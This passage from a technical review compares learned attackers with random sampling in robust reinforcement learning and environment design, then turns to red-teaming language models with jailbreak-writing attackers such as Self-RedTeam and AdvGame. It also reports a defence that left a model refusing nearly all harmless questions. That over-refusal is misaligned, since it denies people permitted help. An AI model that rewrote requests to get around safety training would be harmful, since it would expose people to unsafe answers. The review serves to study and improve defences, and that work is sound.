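Later work found the single attacker less reliable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to walk east while an attacker blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the attacker always blows from the north at a certain point, the robot learns to push north there and may lose its balance when the wind stops. Randomness in the attacker's policy doesn't solve this, because the usual kind of attacker outputs one preferred force plus some noise. The robot can still predict the wind if there is little noise, and the gusts cancel out over time if there is a lot. Either way, the robot never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side. A group of attackers can teach it this, because once the robot learns to resist one of them, another can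 be more effective by blowing from the opposite direction.

In the experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, the attackers add to the defender's motor commands rather than pushing on its body, and they can add at most a quarter of the largest command the defender can give. To check for overfitting, the researchers swapped attackers between training runs. A defender that had trained with one attacker scored well against it but very badly against attackers from other runs, although the task, method and strength limit were the same. This is the search error ε from the theory, and it did not show up in the training reward. Defenders that had trained with three attackers generally held up against the swapped ones.

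Weak attackers could also explain that last result, so the researchers tested the defenders under changed physics, this time including domain randomization. In the "uniform" tests below, one factor scales the mass of the torso and another scales all friction. In the "mixed" tests, different parts of the body have different friction. The ant is a four-legged robot. Each score is the average reward over ten training runs.

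| Task and test | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, uniform | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, mixed | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, uniform | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, uniform | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
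| Ant, mixed | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single attacker made little difference in the uniform tests and slightly worsened the hopper's performance. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results because they had picked the push points by hand. Three or five attackers did better than one in every row except the mixed tests on the ant, where five were no better than one.

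All the methods used the same number of simulator steps. Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the ant, but it had the advantage of training on exactly the ranges of mass and friction used in the uniform tests. On the half-cheetah, it did much worse than no disturbance at all, even in conditions it had trained on. The defender had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range, which is possible when the goal is a high average. After the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization produced the most robust half-cheetah. The results of random sampling therefore depend heavily on the range the designer picks.

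On the hopper's mixed-friction score, which averages eight tests, the defender trained with three attackers and the domain-randomized one were nearly tied, at 1,598 and 1,636. But the domain-randomized defender performed about equally well in all eight tests, while the other's results varied widely. In five tests, the defender trained with three attackers scored about 2,200 and the domain-randomized one about 1,600. In the other three, the attacker-trained defender scored about 600, barely more than a defender trained without attackers, while the domain-randomized one scored about 1,700.

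On the hopper, scores in the mixed tests rose with the number of attackers up to three, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. This may be because the attackers share a fixed number of simulator steps, so each one in a larger group learns from less data.

### Training on the worst few

Drawing attackers at random from a population makes the defender spend as much time on each harmless attacker as on each dangerous one. Training only against the most harmful attacker may prepare the defender for a situation that would never occur in reality. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, compromise by training against the three most harmful of ten attackers. In each iteration, their method runs the defender against all ten and updates the three that did the most harm. It then runs all ten again and trains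 the defender against the three that are now most harmful. The attackers push on the robot's body, as in the 2017 experiments.

Dong and colleagues tested the finished defenders by freezing each one and training new attackers against it, repeating this with ten random seeds. They ran the whole experiment with each of two common learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO. The scores below are normalized rewards.

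| Task and algorithm | No attacker | One attacker | Random draw from ten | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, TRPO | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, TRPO | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

With TRPO, training on the worst three was clearly the best method, scoring about twice as much as the alternatives on the half-cheetah and the walker. With PPO, a single attacker did just as well on the hopper, and the random draw was hardly better than no attacker. The value of a population therefore depends on the learning algorithm. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation for the worst-three method of 0.21 on the half-cheetah with TRPO and 0.43 with PPO.

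Updating only the worst three attackers also helped. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten instead, the hopper's score against new attackers fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the defender could not withstand even the attackers it had trained against. Under changed mass and friction, the worst-three method did best on the hopper and the half-cheetah. However, it uses extra simulator runs to rank its attackers. Dong and colleagues also offer a proof that a modest number of sufficiently different attackers is enough, but the proof gives a minimum for that number, when the argument needs a maximum.

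None of these defenders trained on random disturbances, which were used only as noise in a test. On the half-cheetah, a defender trained against one attacker scored 0.76 under random noise, the same as one trained against the worst three, but did far worse against new attackers. Testing only with random noise would not have shown this difference.

### Making the attacker stronger or more skilled over time

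An overly strong attacker can most easily stop an inexperienced defender from learning when rewards are rare, because it only has to keep the defender from ever reaching one. The safe amount of force also differs widely between tasks. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) set the limit at 1.0 for the hopper and 0.0005 for the acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, because larger forces made the policy collapse on sensitive tasks like the acrobot.

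Reddi and colleagues start with an unskilled attacker and make it more skilled during training, keeping its force limit fixed rather than raising it from a low value. The attacker picks each push with a probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the reward the defender would get after that push and α sets how random the choice is. Suppose the attacker can choose between two pushes, which would leave the defender with rewards of 10 and 8. It picks the more harmful push 52 percent of the time at α = 20 and 88 percent of the time at α = 1. Training begins with a high α, so the early pushes are nearly random. An automatic rule then lowers α as long as the defender's reward stays above a chosen threshold.

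The researchers compared the skill curriculum with other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. The baseline was SAC, an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, trained with no attacker. Under changed physics, the skill curriculum scored 48.7 percent above the baseline on average, compared with 11.7 percent for increasing the force on a fixed schedule and 10.1 percent for ordinary training against one attacker. Applying the automatic rule to the force instead of the skill scored 3.3 percent below the baseline. The skill curriculum was also the only adversarial method to beat the baseline on overall performance, scoring 4.2 percent above it, while ordinary adversarial training scored 5.7 percent below.

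Reddi and colleagues attribute the benefit to easier optimization, since an unskilled attacker makes the early problem simpler, but a weak attacker also makes it simpler and didn't help. Another possible explanation is that nearly random pushes at full strength take the defender through a wide range of states before the attacker starts to concentrate on a few. Training a defender against random pushes throughout would help distinguish the explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

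The researchers also tested the trained defenders against new attackers and, in one task, against stronger wind than in training. In that task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal by crossing a zone where the attacker blew wind at it. The robot trained with the skill curriculum learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand winds four times as strong as in training. The robot trained by ordinary adversarial training never learned to solve the task.

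### Attackers that see inside the defender

If weak search is the problem, giving the attacker more information should help. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2023) let the attacker observe the defender's intended action and its neural network's internal activity at every step. In a simulated football game, attackers that could see the internal activity did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary attackers after 50 million.

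The benefit of white-box attackers was much smaller when the researchers used them for training. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, each defender trained with either no attacker or three attackers that altered its actions. The researchers then tested it without an attacker on an 8-by-8 grid of masses and frictions. Average rewards on the half-cheetah were 902 after training with no attacker, 914 with ordinary attackers and 1,019 with white-box ones. On the hopper they were 673, 645 and 716. Only one of the four statistical comparisons, between white-box and ordinary attackers on the hopper, reached the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers kept only the best 20 of 40 defenders for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

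Casper and colleagues call the training gains modest. One reason may be that they tested the defenders under changed physics, whereas a better attack search should mainly improve protection against attacks. They didn't report a test against new attackers, where the benefit should be largest. They also didn't train a defender on random disturbances. Training against their ordinary attackers, a population of three like that of Vinitsky and colleagues, was hardly better than training without attackers on the half-cheetah and slightly worse on the hopper.

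### Random pushes and larger comparisons in 2026

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares learned and random pushes most directly. They trained defenders to balance a single or double pendulum on a cart, with 20 runs per method. In some runs a learned attacker of the 2017 kind pushed on the pole, and in others a random force pushed on the same part. They also tried a new kind of attacker, and domain randomization of the masses over ranges that covered the test values. For the tests, they removed the attackers and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses.

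On the double pendulum, random pushes did better than the ordinary learned attacker under constant forces of up to 2 and in at least eight of nine combinations of masses. The learned attacker did better only at forces of 4 and 6. On the easier single pendulum, the result reversed. The table gives the average cost for the single pendulum, so lower is better.

| Training on the single pendulum | No force | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
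|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Ordinary learned attacker | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| New attacker | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The random and learned pushes had different strength limits. The random force followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in both tasks, while the learned attacker's force was capped at 2.5 for the single pendulum and 5 for the double one. About 40 percent of the random pushes on the single pendulum were therefore stronger than the attacker's maximum, compared with about 10 percent on the double pendulum. The poor result on the single pendulum may have more to do with the size of the random pushes than with their randomness. The ordinary learned attacker made almost no difference on the single pendulum.

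Lee and Lee score their new attacker differently, dividing the defender's total cost by the total squared force. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the score only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages the attacker from simply pushing as hard as it can. On the double pendulum, the new attacker produced the best defender at every force, with a cost of 0.62 at a force of 2, compared with 2.54 for random pushes. When the pendulum's masses were changed, though, its average lead over random pushes was too small to distinguish from chance.

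*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 17 robust methods and 273 test conditions, with five training runs per method. Domain randomization combined with SAC did best under changed physics and under delays, ahead of the 2017 adversarial method, which targets changed physics. A method that trains against a learned attacker that alters the defender's observations did best under false observations and altered actions. But each method had its own prescribed training budget, and the 2017 method was built on TRPO and PPO, so some of domain randomization's lead may come from SAC.

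The designs differ enough that their results don't simply add up:

| Study | Random disturbances in training | Budget for the random ones | Tested on changed physics | Tested against new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | None | – | Yes | Yes |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Mass and friction | Same simulator steps | Yes | Attackers from other runs |
| Dong and colleagues | None | – | Yes | Yes |
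| Reddi and colleagues | Only as an early stage of the attacker | – | Yes | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | None | – | Yes | No |
| Lee and Lee | Pushes, or masses | Same steps, different force limits | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Physical settings | Each method's own | Yes | Disturbances computed to counter the defender |

None of these studies trains one defender against learned pushes and another against random pushes of equal strength at the same points, then trains new attackers against both. That experiment would show most directly whether the attacker's choices protect against attack. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a variant of the 2017 method, doesn't include it either. It tests its defenders against new attackers on four tasks but leaves plain SAC out of that test on the ground that SAC has no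 attacker. This is a strange reason, since anyone can train an attacker against a finished SAC policy, as Reddi and colleagues did.

Random sampling has some theoretical support as a way to cope with imperfectly known physics. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies simple linear systems whose physics the designer has to estimate from data. With a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomization improves with more data at the best possible rate. The best known guarantee for worst-case design is weaker, and the paper conjectures that this is because worst-case design is more cautious. The result does not cover an opponent who looks for the defender's weak points.

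Severe changes reduce the benefit of all these methods. In Chen and colleagues' tests, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. When they tested two of the strongest methods under several changes at once, both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. A policy can also score well and still be unsafe. In a drawer-opening task, a domain-randomized policy for a robot arm reached 99.6 percent performance but exceeded the safety limit on the arm's joints in every run.

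## Adversarial levels compared with random levels and curricula

Capping the force of an attacker's pushes usually keeps a robot's task possible, but an attacker that builds whole levels is harder to limit, because one badly placed wall can make a maze unsolvable. A level is one complete setting of everything the designer has left open, such as the layout of a maze, the shape of a racetrack or the position in which a run starts. Researchers call the automatic choice of levels unsupervised environment design. Work in this area has compared learned attackers with random sampling more directly than the work on pushes has, and random levels have often done better.

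### Why rewarding failure produces impossible levels

*Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes an early attacker of this kind, which redesigned a maze to lengthen the path of the agent crossing it. The agent's reward was the negative of its path length, and the attacker tried to minimize that reward.

Suppose a defender scores 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. It always succeeds in an empty room, succeeds 30 percent of the time in a winding maze, and never succeeds in a maze where walls seal off the goal. An attacker rewarded for the defender's failures averages 0 in the room, 0.7 in the winding maze and 1 in the sealed maze. It picks the sealed maze and keeps picking it, because practice can't raise the defender's score there. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the defender's score, so it is 0 in the room, 0.7 in the winding maze and 0 in the sealed maze, where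 no defender could succeed. An attacker rewarded for regret therefore picks the winding maze.

Dennis and colleagues compared an attacker that minimized the defender's reward with one scored by regret, using a simulated one-legged robot. They let the attacker's torques grow from a tenth of the defender's strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. The reward-minimizing attacker then held the defender's reward at zero for the rest of training, while the regret-scored attacker kept the task feasible.

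A defender that minimizes its largest regret provably succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure lie far enough apart. Random sampling has no such guarantee, because a policy can fail on a rare level and still have the highest average reward.

### Estimating regret with another learner

PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method, estimates regret using an antagonist, a learner that trains alongside the defender. The attacker builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then obstacles one at a time. The antagonist and the defender each play the finished maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the defender's average score. If the antagonist scores 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6 in four runs and the defender scores 0, 0, 0.4 and 0, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The attacker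 and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate, and the defender learns to lower it.

Faster solutions earn more reward, so the antagonist scores higher in short mazes than in long ones. The attacker therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the defender fails and the antagonist solves, which keeps the curriculum gradual.

However, if both learners fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. Both learners start untrained and practise on the same levels, so they may well share weaknesses. The guarantee for PAIRED assumes that the attacker and the antagonist together have found the best response to the defender, which rules out such shared failures.

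Dennis and colleagues tested their defenders on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED's defenders solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and another hard maze in 18 percent. Defenders trained against a reward-minimizing attacker solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of attempts and never solved the other maze, and those trained on random levels solved neither.

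That comparison favoured PAIRED because its attacker could place up to 50 blocks, while the random levels were limited to 25. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) gave both methods 50 blocks and found that random levels did better. With that many blocks, random mazes had enough structure to train a robust defender, which solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps.

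### Replaying random levels

Jiang and colleagues then cut the budget to 25 blocks to make differences between the methods easier to see, and tested prioritized level replay, which needs no learned level builder. This method draws random levels, has the defender play them, and gives each a score meant to approximate regret. It stores the high-scoring levels and replays them during training, favouring those with high scores and those the defender has not played for a while, whose scores may be out of date.

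The original version trained on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the defender's worst-case regret that gets looser as the share of random levels grows. If a share q of training comes from levels that maximize true regret, and scores span a range of B, then at equilibrium the defender's worst-case regret is within 2B(1 − q) of the best possible. At q = 0.5 the bound equals B, which guarantees nothing, and at q = 1 the gap disappears. They therefore used random levels only to find candidates for replay and trained on replayed levels alone.

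The table gives average test scores (1 is close to perfect) after 250 million simulator steps. The replay-only method learned from about half of those steps.

| Test maze | Random levels | Reward-minimizing attacker | PAIRED | Replay plus random | Replay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Randomly generated mazes | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
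| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all eight | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Training defenders on random levels, whether selected or simply sampled, worked better than training them on levels built by a learned attacker. The methods ranked the same way in a car-racing game, where the researchers tested defenders on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. PAIRED's attacker exploited incidental differences between the two learners, and its tracks became simpler over time. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but random tracks still produced better results.

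The attacker's learning problem is hard. It places dozens of blocks before it gets any reward, and the reward depends on two other learners that keep changing. The attacker adjusts slowly, while a replay memory can switch to a different level at once. But replay can only select levels that the random generator has produced. If a kind of level makes up one in 100,000 random draws, a batch of 5,000 candidates has about a 5 percent chance of containing it, however high its score would be.

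### Editing levels that were already useful

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which extends replay by editing levels from the memory. After the defender trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding a block or moving the goal. The defender plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the memory if its estimated regret is high. This works if similar levels have similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often produces another useful level. Repeated edits can then reach layouts that independent random draws would almost never produce.

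In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's defenders succeeded 53 percent of the time and replay's 25 percent. Defenders trained by the other methods, including random levels and PAIRED, failed. The researchers also trained a two-legged walker on rough terrain, this time including a curriculum called ALP-GMM, which favours levels where the defender's score is changing quickly. These are the shares of test runs that the defenders completed:

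| Terrain | Replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Pits | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Rough ground | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Mixed obstacles | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Extremely hard mixtures | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

All the methods updated the defender the same number of times, but they did not always use the same number of simulator steps. A bigger problem for the comparison is that ACCEL started from the simplest levels, such as empty rooms, while replay started from random ones. Adding editing to replay without the easy start improved performance, but on the walker the easy start mattered more than the editing. Some of ACCEL's lead therefore came from its easy starting levels, which any method could use.

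### Whether the scores measure regret

Replay and ACCEL both depend on a score that approximates regret. Two common scores use the defender's value estimate, which is its prediction of how much reward it will collect from a given state. One averages the amounts by which results exceed the prediction. The other subtracts the prediction from the highest reward the defender has ever earned on the level. If the defender has never solved a level, its highest reward there is low, so this second score can underestimate regret, much as PAIRED can.

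Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across a trained defender's success rates from 0% to 100%. On solvable levels, regret should fall as the success rate rises, but the score based on the highest reward rose slightly. The score based on better-than-predicted results was only weakly related to whether the defender still had something to learn. They suspect the problem lies in the value estimates, because a robot with a limited view predicts its reward badly, so the score partly measures prediction error.

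The levels in the replay memories support the same conclusion. Most of these supposedly hard levels were easy for the defenders. Averaged over training, defenders already solved 84 to 85 percent of attempts on the levels that replay had stored and 94 to 97 percent on those that ACCEL had stored.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score close to true regret. In a task with only success and failure, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the defender's success rate. The score worked very well when they removed unsolvable levels beforehand and badly when they left them in, because 1 − p is high both for unsolvable levels and for levels the defender hasn't learned yet. Regret therefore remains a viable basis for choosing levels, but a practical method needs some way to check that a level is solvable.

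### Sampling by learnability

They instead choose levels that the defender solves only some of the time. If p is its success rate on a level, they define learnability as p(1 − p), following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. The factor p is the chance that a run contains a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The same formula appears in a simple model where a single adjustable number θ sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). As θ rises, p increases at a rate of p(1 − p), so a small increase in θ raises p most when p = 0.5.

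| Success rate p | Reward of an attacker paid for failures | Regret if the level is solvable | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker would choose a level with p = 0 first, but learnability gives that level no weight. Zero weight is right if the level is impossible, but wrong if it exposes a serious weakness that the defender could learn to fix. At p = 0.01 the score is positive but about 25 times lower than at p = 0.5, and it is hard to measure. A defender with a 1 percent success rate fails all of ten attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, so the level usually looks like an impossible one.

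A level with a 1 percent success rate also gets the same learnability score as one with a 1 percent failure rate. A safety engineer might want to train on a level where the robot falls once in a hundred runs, but that level scores far lower than one where the robot falls half the time.

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues' method draws 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, trains on them for 50 updates and draws again. The chosen levels had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for those in the replay and ACCEL memories. To test the defenders, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each defender did worst, and ran that defender on them again. The repeat matters because a few unlucky runs can make a defender look worse on a level than it is.

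With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but learnability sampling did clearly better on the worst ones. With four robots, learnability sampling beat both random levels and all the regret-based methods, none of which beat random levels. It also did best on the worst levels of a standard maze task, although most methods were about equal on hand-designed mazes.

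The extra trial runs take little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel. In the single-robot task, the researchers gave learnability sampling fewer updates so that it took no more computing time than ACCEL. In a task with changing rules, they matched its computing time to that of replay. The four-robot comparison used equal numbers of updates, and a learnability run took about 25 hours on one type of graphics card, compared with 18 for ACCEL.

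Part of the benefit comes from excluding levels that the defender always or never solves, but the shape of the formula also matters. Weighting all other levels equally still beat the regret-based methods, though by a smaller margin than p(1 − p) did. When the researchers moved the peak of the score to different solve rates, 0.6 worked best and 0.99 worked poorly. Using learnability as the score in replay and ACCEL also improved those methods, which supports the view that their original scores had limited their performance.

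### Regret that practice cannot remove

Even exact regret can concentrate training on levels where the defender can no longer improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the defender. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The defender can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. The best policy for each maze earns 1, so the regret is 1 and no training can lower it.

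Suppose the attacker can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9. The defender's regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, even if it always fails. An attacker that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the defender may never learn to solve ordinary ones. The minimax guarantee still holds, because the defender's largest regret is as low as it can be.

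Beukman and colleagues reproduced the problem with a game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The defender can see the correct lever on some levels but not on others, and rewards on the hidden levels are ten times as large. Random guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is never more than 2. Replay with exact regret therefore trained its defender almost entirely on hidden levels. The defender reached the best possible success rate on those levels, about 1.6 percent, but failed on the visible levels, where a perfect score was possible.

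Their remedy is to train in stages. The method minimizes regret over all levels, freezes the defender's behavior in situations that occur on the highest-regret levels, and then repeats the process on levels the defender can tell apart from those. In the lever game, this produced perfect play on the visible levels without reducing performance on the hidden ones. In a walking task with a similar trap, a four-legged robot trained this way scored 257 on ordinary walking, compared with −50 for replay. The method requires information about which sequences of observations can occur on which levels, which is rarely available outside small simulators.

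Learnability sampling doesn't reliably avoid the trap. A defender that guesses evenly in the T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time, so those mazes keep the maximum score of 0.25 forever. The hidden levers would score only about 0.015, because guessing almost never works there. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. The T-shaped mazes meet both conditions but still cause trouble because the defender lacks information.

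Beukman and colleagues built their tests to show stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that crude estimates of regret lead to the same levels being chosen repeatedly less often than exact regret does, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

### Starting states from archives and goals

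If a defender reaches an awkward position once in 1,000 runs, it needs about 100,000 full runs to practise there 100 times. If the simulator can start from a saved state at that position, 100 short runs are enough.

Go-Exploit (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) is a variant of AlphaZero, the program that learns board games by playing itself. AlphaZero begins every training game at the opening position and varies only the first few moves, so it encounters a limited range of later positions. Go-Exploit starts games from an archive of positions reached in its own earlier games or searches. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, it learned from less data than AlphaZero and became stronger. Games that start partway through are also shorter, so the same amount of play supplies more independent results. Positions from other sources, such as attacks, enter the archive only if the designer adds them.

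*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) builds a curriculum backwards from the goal. To teach a robot to put a key in a lock, the method starts with the key already in place and takes random actions to find nearby states. The robot practises from those states, and the method keeps the ones where the robot succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time. It then takes random actions from these to find states farther away.

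Working backwards from the goal can help with distant starting states, which the learnability formula gives no weight while their success rate p is 0. Practice from states closer to the goal can raise p until the method selects them. Editing does something similar for layouts if a series of small changes connects an easy level to the hard one. Working backwards requires a known goal state and a simulator that can start from any state. It also covers only states that random actions can reach from the goal, which may exclude those that follow a strange move by an opponent.

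### Choosing between the methods

Random levels work well when random sampling already produces the difficulties that matter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes their good results in robotics and in the magnetic control of fusion plasmas. According to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), random levels can compete with other methods in simple environments but fall behind in complex ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that finding difficult levels by sampling, as replay does, gets harder as environments grow, which is a reason to return to learned level builders. However, it also finds that current estimates of regret are too poor to train those builders well.

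Results on individual tasks vary widely. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) compares random levels with replay in mazes where the defender must also carry out a task, such as finding a key of a certain colour. On one four-room maze, when the method chose tasks and layouts independently, defenders trained with replay succeeded in 62 percent of attempts and those trained on random levels in 6 percent. When the choice of task depended on the layout, the figures were 20 and 28 percent, with very wide error ranges. On several larger mazes, defenders failed under every version of the training.

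*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026) compares methods for training four-legged robots on varied terrain, giving each method the same learning algorithm and training budget. In one set of results, a curriculum over terrain scored about the same as a mix of random levels. PAIRED and ACCEL scored higher than the random levels, though some of the gaps were small, and replay scored lower. The learned attacker therefore did better relative to random levels here than in Jiang and colleagues' mazes, where random levels beat it.

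Learnability is the better choice for training a generally competent defender when simulation takes little compute and many levels are impossible. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted learnability. An attacker scored by regret makes more sense when someone may deliberately look for the defender's weak points, provided the designer can check which levels are solvable. Such an attacker keeps a solvable level in the training data even if the defender has never succeeded there, and those are the levels a real opponent would use.

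How defenders are tested after training can affect which method looks best. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained teams of four defenders against enemy units chosen by either a learned or a random attacker. After 500 games, the team facing the learned attacker survived for 83 steps on average, and the team facing the random attacker survived for 216. The first team spread out to meet several threats in 93 percent of games, compared with 13 percent for the second. But each team played only its own training opponent, so the second team may have survived longer just because its enemies were weaker, and the first team's coordination may not help against other opponents. Rutherford and colleagues' test is fairer because it measures every method on the same 10,000 levels. However, those levels are drawn at random, so they would probably not reveal a failure that occurs on one level in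 a million, which an attacker could still find.

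## Language models trained against learned attackers

Random levels compete well with learned attackers partly because a generator can produce playable mazes with little computation. There is no equally simple generator for the states of a language model. A state is all the text the model has received and written so far: the developer's instructions, earlier messages, anything read from files or tools, and the reply in progress. Nearly all random strings of words are gibberish, so training a defender on uniformly drawn states would be useless. In practice, random sampling means drawing requests from a fixed collection or from a second language model that gets no feedback on which requests work.

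Most of the experiments below train the defender on one request and one reply at a time, so the distribution of training states depends mainly on which requests the attacker writes, and states from later in a conversation never appear.

The defender also needs harmless requests in training, or it may learn to refuse everything. Published defences sometimes come close to refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested one called latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of rewriting its input. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, much safer on harmful requests, but the model then answered only 0.4 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 92 percent. These questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

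### Adversarial examples written by people

People wrote adversarial examples before learned attackers could write good ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either normally or with the aim of fooling a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources.

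Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they ran 20 rounds of data collection on a task where a model decides whether a passage supports a statement. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26 percent fewer errors on an expert-made test set than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and grammar. The model improved over the rounds, so the people writing the examples had to keep finding new weaknesses. Co-training automates that process, but a learned attacker may not vary its attacks as much as a group of people would.

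### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender and updates the same weights for both roles after each round. The roles have opposing rewards, so the method normalizes them separately. The requests come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and half of them are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

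Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at an exact equilibrium answers every request safely. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0. If the defender answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two could not have been at an equilibrium.

The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. In the training run that Liu and colleagues plot, nearly 100 percent of the defender's answers were harmless. Yet their five finished models gave harmful answers to between 21 and 54 percent of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get around a model's safety training. The gap is an example of the search error ε, because the attacker had stopped finding failures that were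 still there.

### Two models and pairwise comparisons

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will also be unsafe as a defender. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of each seed request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two chosen answers to decide which version was the better attack. If only one version keeps the meaning of the seed request, that version wins automatically.

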